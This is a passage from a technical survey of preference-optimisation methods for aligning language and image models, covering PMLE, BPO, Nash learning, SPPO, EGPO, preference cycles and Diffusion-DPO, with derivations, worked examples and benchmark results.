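Suppose the reward model scores C one point above B, so $\hat p = 0.73$. The policy initially gives C a probability of 0.2 and B 0.3, so $p_\theta = 0.40$ with $\gamma = 1$. Training raises C relative to B with a weight of 0.33, the difference between the two predictions. It stops raising C when C is 2.7 times as likely as B, even if the only recorded comparison was unanimous. A finite stopping point therefore depends on the reward model not being overconfident, and Yun and colleagues recommend regularising it or stopping its training early.

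REBEL, an earlier method, also fits a reward model's comparisons of pairs, but it uses a squared error to make the gap between log-ratios proportional to the gap in reward. Yun and colleagues argue that the squared error has no clear statistical justification, whereas the log loss above follows from the assumption about people's choices.

**The reverse-KL objective** also starts with a reward model. Under the assumption, the reward model implies a distribution proportional to $e^{\hat r/\gamma}$, and minimising the policy's reverse KL divergence from it gives

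$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] + \gamma\, \mathcal{H}(\pi) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy. The unknown normalising constant drops out, and PPO can optimise the rest. With $\gamma = 0$ this is RLHF.

The optimum shows how the reference model returns:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta+\gamma}\right)$$

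With $\beta = \gamma = 1$, the exponent on the reference probability is one half, and the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.43. RLHF with a penalty weight of 2 gives 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35, so the entropy bonus moves probability from A to C.

### What the guarantees assume

In this framework, an RLHF policy never reaches the ideal model if $\beta$ stays fixed, however much data it is trained on, and it collapses onto the highest-reward response if $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. Yun and colleagues illustrate this in a simulation with ten prompts and ten possible outputs. As the data grew from 32 to 65,536 comparisons, the reverse-KL policy kept approaching the ideal model, while RLHF's error levelled off. However, they simulated the choices using their own preference model, and RLHF was never designed to recover the ideal model.

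For PMLE with no KL penalty, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ideal}} \,\|\, \hat\pi)\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{C_\Pi}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could produce. The bound is $O(1/n)$, so doubling the data halves it. A closely related earlier analysis would give $1/\sqrt{n}$, which needs four times the data for the same improvement.

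The first assumption is realisability, which means that the ideal model must be one of the policies in $\Pi$. The second is coverage, measured by the coefficient $C_\Pi$, which compares a policy's error on responses from the ideal model with its error on the responses that annotators saw. No finite coefficient exists if the data compare only A and C and $\Pi$ includes a policy that has the right ratio between A and C but is wrong about B.

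Preference distillation has the same bound when it uses the same responses. It can do better with responses from a strong base model that covers the ideal model's outputs well. The reverse-KL objective has a different bound:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta} + \frac{C_{\mathcal{R}}}{\gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal{R}|}{\delta}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible reward models. Coverage now matters only for the reward model, because the policy trains on its own responses. This helps if reward models are simpler than policies, which is plausible when judging an answer is easier than writing one. The proof also assumes that some policy in $\Pi$ can match the distribution implied by each reward model.

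All three bounds hide a constant that grows exponentially with $R$, the largest distance of any log-probability from its average. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the constant in the PMLE proof is about 300,000, and log-probabilities of real texts differ by far more than 1. The bounds therefore show how error shrinks with more data but give no usable estimate of how much data a language model needs. They also assume no penalty ($\beta = 0$), while most of the experiments used one.

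### Summaries and chat

Yun and colleagues first tuned two Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones on 600 test posts, and the table gives averages over three runs. The team then tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. In that experiment they did not test the reverse-KL objective, which differs from the RLHF objective only by the entropy term.

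| Method | Summaries, 2.8B | Summaries, 6.9B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3 | 55.6 | 44.7 | 43.9 | 45.1 |
| PMLE | 49.1 | 59.0 | 53.2 | 50.4 | 46.5 |
| REBEL | 71.0 | 82.5 | 52.0 | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| Preference distillation | 73.8 | 83.9 | 54.5 | 46.9 | 41.9 |
| RLHF | 72.0 | 82.0 | – | – | – |
| Reverse KL | 73.0 | 84.0 | – | – | – |

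Each new objective beat its closest existing method at summarisation, but only by 1 to 3.4 points, with standard deviations of about 1 point between runs. A gap of over 20 points separated DPO and PMLE from the four methods that used a reward model and generated new responses. Those four also trained for about two and a half days on four A100 chips, compared with three hours for DPO and six for PMLE.

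The reverse-KL objective could differ only slightly from RLHF in this experiment. Its penalty weight was 0.05 and its entropy weight was 0.01, so the exponent on the reference probability was 0.83, close to the exponent of 1 in RLHF. The experiment is therefore a weak test of a target that leaves out the reference model.

PMLE's summarisation policy moved about half as far from the reference model as DPO's, with a KL divergence of 31 against 64 at the smaller size. Yun and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty. But the penalty's weight was only 0.00001, so by the end of training it added about 0.0003 to a loss that starts at 0.69. PMLE also used a third of DPO's learning rate and batches eight times as large, so it made fewer and smaller updates, which may explain much of the difference.

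In the chat experiment, PMLE used no KL penalty, so its loss is reference-free and much like SimPO's. With $\gamma = 0.005$, the score of a 400-token response is twice its average log-probability per token, the same as in SimPO with $\beta = 2$. PMLE's length-controlled win rate of 53.2% is also close to the 53.7% that Meng and colleagues reported for SimPO on the same starting model. They reported 48.2% for DPO, compared with 44.7% in the PMLE experiment, so part of PMLE's lead over DPO probably comes from a weaker baseline.

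### Probabilities in place of labels

The summarisation results do not separate the benefit of a reward model's probabilities from the benefit of new responses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) isolates the benefit of the probabilities on a fixed dataset. Its method, DP3O, keeps DPO's log-ratios, scaled by $\beta$, and therefore has the same target distribution. DP3O trains the policy to predict a mixture of the recorded label and a reward model's probability.

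Yun and colleagues used a Mistral-based reward model in place of the annotators to relabel Anthropic-HH, and later used the same model to judge the results. Pythia-2.8B had an average win rate of 68.0% with DP3O and 63.3% with DPO. Matching differences in reward with a squared error gave 64.6%, which supports their choice of a log loss. Softening every label by the same amount did worse than DPO, so the gain came from the reward model's information about each pair.

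Zhang and colleagues also found evidence that reward models are simpler to learn. When they flipped labels at random, a policy trained through its log-ratios could memorise the flipped labels, but a reward model built on the same network could not. A reward model needs only one weight for each of the network's internal features, whereas a policy needs a separate set of weights for every token in the vocabulary.

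DP3O's probabilities remained useful when many labels were wrong. With 30% of preferences reversed, DP3O scored 59.6% and DPO scored 49.1%. But DP3O did not fully replace on-policy data. With clean labels, three rounds of DPO on newly generated responses reached 72.7%, but took 2.7 hours of training, compared with 1.6 for DP3O.

The gains were smaller on larger models. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% with DPO to 17.6% for Mistral-7B, and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama 3 8B. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, the benefit depends on how accurate the reward model is, because its errors pass to the policy.

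### Does probability match preference?

Long texts have low total probabilities, even under a model that usually writes them. Suppose the ideal model gives the 50-token and 150-token answers from the SimPO example log-probabilities of −60 and −150. With $\gamma = 1$, the assumption implies that people are $e^{90}$ times as likely to choose the short answer as the long one. Lowering $\gamma$ reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. People would still choose the short answer 71% of the time with $\gamma = 0.01$ and 61% of the time with $\gamma = 0.005$.

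Dumoulin and colleagues tested the problem by training a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, then using its probabilities to simulate an annotator choosing between sentences of different lengths. With $\gamma = 1$, the simulated annotator chose sentences of at most 20 tokens over sentences of at least 30 about 97% of the time, although the model would almost never generate a short one. Real preference data tend to favour longer responses slightly, which is the opposite of what the uncorrected assumption predicts.

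Dividing each log-probability by the response's length cut the preference for short sentences to about 5%. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that training can still recover the ideal model after this correction if annotators also follow the corrected rule. This result provides a justification for SimPO's length normalisation, which the entropy derivation does not. Yun and colleagues use the same $\gamma$ for every response and capped summaries at 53 tokens, which limited the possible effect of length on that experiment.

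Length is one case of a more general difficulty. Suppose the ideal model gives one answer half the time, and otherwise gives a second, equally good answer in one of 100 equally likely wordings. Each wording then has a probability of 0.5%. With $\gamma = 1$, people would be expected to choose the first answer over any wording of the second 99% of the time, though they have no reason to prefer it. Dividing by length does not fix this when all the answers are equally long.

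The assumption also treats all annotators as one person. Dumoulin and colleagues give the example of two people rating coffee, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot. A policy trained on their pooled choices learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither wants. Similarly, when one simulated annotator liked short sentences and another liked long ones, the tuned language model wrote many medium-length sentences. When a single simulated annotator liked both, the model learned to write both. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who made each choice, but the approach failed on the language models.

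### Bregman preference optimisation

Another proposal keeps the posterior as its target and changes how training approaches it. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, start from the ratio between two responses at DPO's optimum:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{P(y_l \succ y_w \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

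In the running example with $\beta = 1$, C should be $0.4 \times 7.4 \approx 3$ times as likely as A, while the ideal model above produces it 7.4 times as often. The probability ratios between outputs determine the whole distribution, so the policy can learn them without a reward model or the sum $Z(x)$.

Bregman preference optimisation (BPO) compares the odds against the preferred response in the data with the policy's version of those odds:

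$$R_\theta = \left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]^{\beta} = e^{-u}$$

where $u$ is the expression inside the sigmoid in DPO's loss, and $\beta$ scales the log-ratios. For C against A, $R_\theta$ starts at 1 and should fall to $0.12/0.88 \approx 0.14$.

The mismatch is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function $h$ lies above a straight line that touches it at another point. The true odds are unknown, but averaging over comparisons with the opposite outcome supplies the missing term. Swapping the two responses turns $R_\theta$ into $1/R_\theta$, which leads to

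$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[h'(R_\theta)R_\theta - h(R_\theta) - h'(1/R_\theta)\big]$$

One choice of $h$ gives $\log(1 + R_\theta)$, which is the DPO loss. Every valid choice has the same optimum, but each weights the training pairs differently. The version that Kim and colleagues favour, scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), widens the gap $u$ with a weight of

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(e^{-(\lambda+1)u} + e^{\lambda u}\right)$$

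The setting $\lambda$ controls how much weight goes to pairs that the policy already separates clearly. The weight starts at 0.5, as in DPO. At $u = 2$, it is 1.85 with $\lambda = 1$, compared with 0.12 for DPO. If annotators choose C 88% of the time, the opposing comparisons have 7.4 times as much weight at that point, which still offsets their lower frequency.

If annotators always choose C, nothing counters the push to widen the gap. For any positive $\lambda$, this push grows as the gap widens, and the loss has no lower limit, so SBA worsens DPO's problem with unanimous labels. Kim and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that each response has some chance of being chosen. In their tests, raising $\lambda$ from −0.5, where SBA behaves much like DPO, improved results only up to a point.

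GPT-4 compared responses from Pythia-2.8B, tuned on Anthropic-HH, with the dataset's preferred responses. SBA won 57.0% of comparisons and DPO won 48.5%. The reported win rates are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 comparisons per method and a margin of error of about 7 points. SBA's outputs were also more varied, with an entropy of 3.01 against DPO's 2.80. Methods that measured divergence from the reference model differently usually improved on either win rate or entropy and did worse on the other. On Reddit summarisation, SBA won 61% of comparisons with human-preferred summaries and DPO won 47%.

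BPO can also use SimPO's score in place of DPO's. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, this raised SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 55.9%, and its Arena-Hard score from 36.5% to 38.0%. On Mistral-7B, BPO raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.0 points to 19.1%, and SimPO's by 2.2 points to 23.7%. The highest scores for both models came from the SimPO versions, which have no reference model in the target.

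## Nash learning and self-play for preferences that form cycles

The posterior and the ideal model both give each response a single score. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores can match these majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 70% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.85, so the three gaps would sum to 2.54, but score gaps around any cycle must sum to zero.

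If the data contain each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so RLHF and DPO leave the reference model unchanged. Uneven data can do more harm. If annotators never compared C with A, the fitted scores would predict that A beats C 84% of the time, although A wins only 30% of those comparisons. With a weak KL penalty, the policy would then almost always produce A.

### A policy that no other policy beats

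Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a goal that needs no scores. Let $p(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the chance that an annotator prefers a response from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. The goal is the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; p(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a game between two policies, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The game is symmetric, so no opponent beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

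Suppose a policy produces the cycle's answers A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. An opponent that always answers A wins with probability $0.5 + 0.2(b-c)$, one that always answers B wins with probability $0.5 + 0.2(c-a)$, and one that always answers C wins with probability $0.5 + 0.2(a-b)$. These probabilities sum to 1.5, so unless all three equal 0.5, at least one opponent wins more than half the time. All three equal 0.5 only when $a = b = c = 1/3$. The reference model, which produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, loses 54% of the time to an opponent that always answers C.

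If A beat B 90% of the time instead of 70%, the equilibrium probabilities would be 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.5 for C. C would get the largest share because it beats A, even though A would have the highest average chance of winning.

Munos and colleagues also subtract a KL penalty from each player's payoff, with $\beta$ as its weight, as in RLHF. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

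$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{p(y \succ \pi^* \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

The policy appears on both sides, so training has to approach the solution in steps. For the 70% cycle, the solutions are:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

### Nash learning from human feedback

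The method begins with a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a person would prefer the first. Because it reads both responses together, it can represent a cycle. The training algorithm, Nash-MD, then repeats two steps. It mixes the current policy with the reference model, and it raises the probability of responses that do well against the mixture:

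$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, p(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. In the first step of the example, A beats the reference model 52% of the time, B 44% and C 54%. With $\eta = 1$, the probabilities change from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to about 0.51, 0.28 and 0.21.

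Many older algorithms for such games only guarantee that the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium. Using that average is impractical for language models because it requires storing and running every past version. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest Nash-MD policy approaches the equilibrium, with a KL divergence between the two of at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$ after $T$ updates. This bound shrinks slowly, taking about 8,000 updates to reach 0.1 when $\beta = 0.1$.

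The language-model version samples one response from the policy and another from a token-by-token version of the mixture. It then applies a policy gradient, using the preference model's output as the reward. In a summarisation test judged by PaLM 2, a Google model, the best version trained against a mixture that gave the reference model a weight of one-eighth. It beat an RLHF policy 60% of the time and a policy trained purely against itself 59% of the time. A policy trained only to beat the reference model lost to RLHF 85% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with RLHF is not fair, because the two approaches used different learned models of preference.

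### Self-play preference optimisation

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, replaced the policy gradient with a simple regression. Their method, SPPO, starts from a classic update for games:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_t(x)}\,\pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, p(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)$$

Taking logarithms shows that the log-ratio between the new and old policies should equal $\eta\, p(y \succ \pi_t) - \log Z_t$. DPO and IPO cancel the normalising sum, but SPPO replaces $\log Z_t$ with $\eta/2$, which is accurate when $\eta$ is small because a policy beats itself exactly half the time. Each round then has four steps:

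1. The current policy writes five responses to each prompt.
2. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares them all. A response's average result is its estimated win probability, $\hat p$.
3. The best and worst of the five enter the training set.
4. Training minimises the squared loss

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left(\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2$$

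Suppose the five samples are two As, two Bs and one C. The estimated win probabilities of A, B and C are 0.54, 0.46 and 0.50, so with $\eta = 1$ their target log-ratios are 0.04, −0.04 and 0. A scores higher than C in this sample, although C wins more often against the full policy. SPPO's pointwise loss rises if the preferred response's probability falls, which discourages likelihood displacement.

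SPPO's guarantee covers only the average of the policies from all rounds. In the three-response cycle, an exact update increases the forward KL divergence from the equilibrium unless the policy is already there. Successive policies therefore circle the equilibrium while their average approaches it. The theorem also requires a step size that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, whereas the experiments used three rounds, kept the last policy and set $\eta$ to 1,000. At that value, a response that wins 60% of the time has a target log-ratio of 100, but a response with a log-probability of −60 can reach a log-ratio of at most 60. The theory therefore motivates the loss but provides little evidence about the models trained with it.

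Wu and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, using a third of them in each round. They also ran DPO and IPO for three rounds under the same conditions. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the untuned model scored 17.1%.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 | 2,189 |
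| IPO | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 | 2,163 |

SPPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 22.9% to 38.8% and Mistral's Arena-Hard score from 12.6% to 23.3%. It also kept Mistral's GSM8K score at about 42%, while three rounds of DPO lowered it to 32%.

Part of the lead over DPO may come from tuning. Another group, Snorkel, used three rounds of DPO with the same prompts and preference model to train a model that scored 26.4%, only 2.1 points behind SPPO. The final IPO policy beat the final SPPO policy when PairRM was the judge. PairRM's preferences define the game that SPPO is meant to solve, so SPPO's better benchmark scores do not show that it came closer to the equilibrium. Wu and colleagues suggest that IPO won by exploiting PairRM's bias towards long answers. A later variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), treats the raw win probabilities as poorly calibrated and adjusts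 them for how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning.

### Online IPO has the same equilibrium

Offline IPO's optimum depends on each response's chance of beating the distribution $\mu$ that the data came from. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, studied an online version that samples both responses from the current policy $\pi$. Replacing $\mu$ with $\pi$ turns IPO's optimum into the equilibrium condition above, so online IPO leads to the equilibrium of the regularised game, although Azar and colleagues had not designed IPO with games in mind. Its average gradient also points in the same direction as the gradient of self-play, in which a policy improves against a copy of itself.

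Online DPO generally has a different solution from online IPO. For example, if annotators prefer one of two responses to a prompt 70% of the time and $\beta = 0.1$, online DPO stops at a log-ratio gap of 8.5 and online IPO at 2.

Calandriello and colleagues compared online methods on summarisation, using a policy with 770 million parameters and PaLM 2 as the judge. Online IPO beat online DPO 61% of the time, beat Nash-MD's policy-gradient version 62% of the time, and beat reinforcement learning on a reward model 79% of the time. The last comparison favours IPO, because the researchers chose the reinforcement learning policy after 10,000 steps and let the others train for up to 30,000. IPO-MD, which samples both responses from a mixture of the policy and the reference model, beat Nash-MD 61% of the time. The two methods have the same solution for the same settings, so the difference may come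 from training. IPO's loss adjusts both responses in each comparison, which can make the gradient less noisy, while Nash-MD adjusts only one.

### EGPO and faster convergence

Later theory has concentrated on making the latest policy converge quickly. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, adapt a technique that looks one step ahead:

$$\log \pi_{t+\frac12}(y) = (1-\eta\beta)\log \pi_t(y) + \eta\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \eta\, p(y \succ \pi_t) + \text{const}$$

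$$\log \pi_{t+1}(y) = (1-\eta\beta)\log \pi_t(y) + \eta\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \eta\, p(y \succ \pi_{t+\frac12}) + \text{const}$$

The first line produces a trial policy. The second updates the starting policy against that trial policy. When preferences form a cycle, a policy that updates only against its current self is always responding to a version it is about to replace, so it tends to circle. Updating against the trial policy reduces this circling.

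The KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium then shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\beta$ per update, whereas Nash-MD's bound is of order $1/T$ after $T$ updates. Noise in the estimated preferences adds a constant error without slowing convergence. But the proof requires $\eta \le 1/(\beta + 2N + 1)$, where $N$ is the number of possible responses. With three responses and $\beta = 0.1$, the divergence halves about every 49 updates at the largest permitted step. For a language model, $N$ is so large that this step is practically zero.

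Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO on safety prompts with Gemma-2-2B as the policy. A second copy of the model, trained on public preference data, replaced human annotators and also judged the results. At their best checkpoints, EGPO beat the reference model 77% of the time, compared with 73% for both Nash-MD and online IPO. Magnetic preference optimisation, another method with a guarantee of fast convergence, beat the reference model 72% of the time and narrowly lost to EGPO, winning 47% to 49% of their direct comparisons. All the methods trained for the same number of epochs, but each full EGPO update uses more compute because it takes two steps where the others take one.

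These proofs assume that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, which isn't true in a neural network. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies the form of self-play equivalent to online IPO for policies whose parameters are shared across responses. It proves that the latest policy converges with high probability, but also identifies a possible source of instability. To address this, it proposes Nash Prox, which embeds the self-play updates in a proximal point scheme. The scheme solves a series of easier games, each of which keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself.

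### Cycles within a person and cycles within a group

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when no member's preferences do. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard example, the Condorcet paradox. One-third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds of the group then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

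However, disagreement alone cannot produce the 70% cycle. In any consistent ranking, at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" are true, so the three percentages can sum to at most 200%, but here they sum to 210%. If the same people judged all three pairs, at least a tenth of them must have made cyclic choices themselves.

According to Raheja and Pochhi, one person's preferences can form a cycle because different attributes decide different comparisons. Suppose response A is short and rough, C is long and accurate, and B is in between on both. Someone who ignores small differences in accuracy may prefer A to B and B to C because each is shorter, but prefer C to A because the difference in accuracy between them is too large to ignore.

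When the cycle comes from disagreement between groups, the equilibrium's varied answers give each group its favourite some of the time. It is less clear that varying the answers serves a single person with cyclic preferences better than choosing one answer would.

### What one policy can learn from mixed annotators

Disagreement between annotators causes problems even without cycles. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, assume that annotators belong to several types, each with its own rewards, and that each type's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. They argue that a single policy should maximise the average reward across people.

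DPO does something else. With unlimited data, it ranks log-ratios by Borda count, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative. In one example, three equally common types judge summaries:

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they beat each of the two alternatives 50.3% of the time, so DPO ranks them first. Nash learning doesn't solve this problem. Because of these majorities, the equilibrium policy without a KL penalty always produces a medium summary.

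More anonymous labels would not help, because they show how many people prefer a response but not how strongly. Suppose 70% of people favour B by 1.8 points and 30% favour A by 10 points. B wins 60% of comparisons, although A has the higher average reward. The labels would be the same if everyone slightly favoured B. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the ranking by average reward from such data.

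Knowing more about the annotators makes it possible to improve on DPO. When two labels come from the same person, a model can estimate how much the reward difference between two responses varies from person to person, which allows an approximate correction to DPO. If every type of annotator labels every pair, an exact method exists, but it learns only from pairs on which all types agree. With more than three types, any loss of this kind that finds the right policy must discard the pairs on which they disagree. The practical alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average their scores, relabel the data with the averages and run DPO.

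Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text, and tuned Llama-3-8B on their choices. Ordinary DPO ranked 67.4% of test pairs in line with average reward, and the loss based on agreement ranked 71.7% in line with it. The improvement is modest given that the agreement-based loss needed all three types to label each pair repeatedly until they agreed.

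### How common cycles are

Liu and colleagues prove that scores can match every majority preference if and only if there are no cycles. They randomly drew the share of the population holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. Under their model, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

That result matters less in practice than it seems to. It assumes limits on how much better one response can be than another, but a language model's possible outputs range from excellent answers to nonsense. A single cycle among thousands of responses also counts, even if every response in it is poor. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them all, so the equilibrium policy always produces the fourth.

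There is little direct evidence that preferences form cycles. Munos and colleagues' summarisation results contain a cycle among three policies: RLHF beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat a policy averaged over training 51.2% of the time, and the averaged policy beat RLHF 51.0% of the time, but margins this small could be noise. Zhou and colleagues describe their simulated annotator as non-transitive because magnetic preference optimisation beat Nash-MD directly but did worse than Nash-MD against the reference model. However, if the models in their table are ranked by which one won the majority of comparisons in each pair, all seven fall into a consistent order.

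Cycles appear more readily when the rankings being combined come from different criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters on which language model is better, and finds at least one cycle in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. The analysis searched many combinations of measures and models for a single cycle, so this figure does not estimate how often people's preferences are cyclic.

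### Equilibria without cycles

Supporters of Nash learning reply that the equilibrium is useful even if cycles are rare. One reason is that, if the preference model is accurate, the equilibrium doesn't depend on how often each response appears in the data, whereas the Borda count does. Using 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, Shirali and colleagues found that changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking in 20% of cases.

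The goals can also differ when preferences form no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley–Terry scores rank B first because of its large win over C. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy always chooses A, which a majority prefers to either alternative.

Munos and colleagues point out that maximising reward may not maximise the chance of winning, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. For example, one policy might always earn a reward of 1, while another earns 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The first would beat the second about 51% of the time, though the second's average reward is three times as high. This conflict matters when limits on the policy prevent it from always giving the best response.

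*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives a more general argument for the equilibrium. It assumes that each user follows the Bradley–Terry model, with personal utilities between 0 and 1, and multiplies differences in utility by a factor $s$ that sets how sharply choices respond to them. For large $s$, Nash learning guarantees about $2/s$ of the highest average utility that any policy could achieve under the same KL limit. No method can guarantee more from one comparison per user. RLHF and DPO can fall to about half that level without a KL limit, and exponentially lower with one. These are worst cases, and RLHF may serve a particular population better.

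Liu and colleagues add that the equilibrium can preserve minority preferences, because it mixes several responses when no single response beats all the others. But when one does, the equilibrium without a KL penalty produces only that response. For example, if 51% of people prefer one of two answers, it never produces the answer that the other 49% prefer.

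## Preference tuning for image generators

Every method so far uses the probability that the policy assigns to a response, which a language model calculates one token at a time. Most image generators are diffusion models, which can't calculate this probability exactly. A diffusion model is trained on images with random amounts of noise added, and learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, often taking 50 steps, with the text prompt guiding each prediction. Many different sequences of steps can end in the same image, and computing its exact probability would require summing over all of them, which is infeasible.

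### Diffusion-DPO compares denoising errors

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the log-ratio with something measurable. As Wang, Ermon and colleagues explain in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), it treats an image as having become more probable if the policy removes noise from it better than the reference model does. Training adds noise $\epsilon$ to an image $y$, giving a noisy version $y_t$, and asks both models to predict the noise. The difference in their squared errors is

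$$d_\theta(y) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)\|^2$$

which is negative when the policy does better. The loss is DPO's, with these differences in place of log-ratios:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(u), \qquad u = -\beta\big(d_\theta(y_w) - d_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ scales the errors. It absorbs the number of noise levels, usually 1,000, so its values often run to the thousands.

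The substitution requires several approximations. The derivation first replaces the probability of the finished image with that of a whole denoising sequence. Each step in a sequence is a normal distribution, so the log-ratio for one step reduces to a difference between squared errors. Jensen's inequality then gives an upper bound on the loss that needs only one randomly chosen step at a time. Running the model's own sequence backwards from a finished image is impractical, so training adds noise to the image instead.

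The loss depends only on the gap between the two differences, so it can fall even when the policy becomes worse at denoising both images. This is the equivalent of likelihood displacement for image generators. Suppose $\beta = 2{,}000$ and the reference model has an error of 0.100 on both images. If the policy's error rises to 0.101 on the preferred image and 0.103 on the rejected one, $u$ is 4 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02.

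Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Diffusion-SDPO* that tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO widened the gap between the errors on the preferred and rejected images, as intended, but both errors tended to rise. This happens because an update that raises the error on the rejected image can also raise it on the preferred one. With long training, the images became oversaturated and developed texture artefacts.

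### DMPO reverses the divergence

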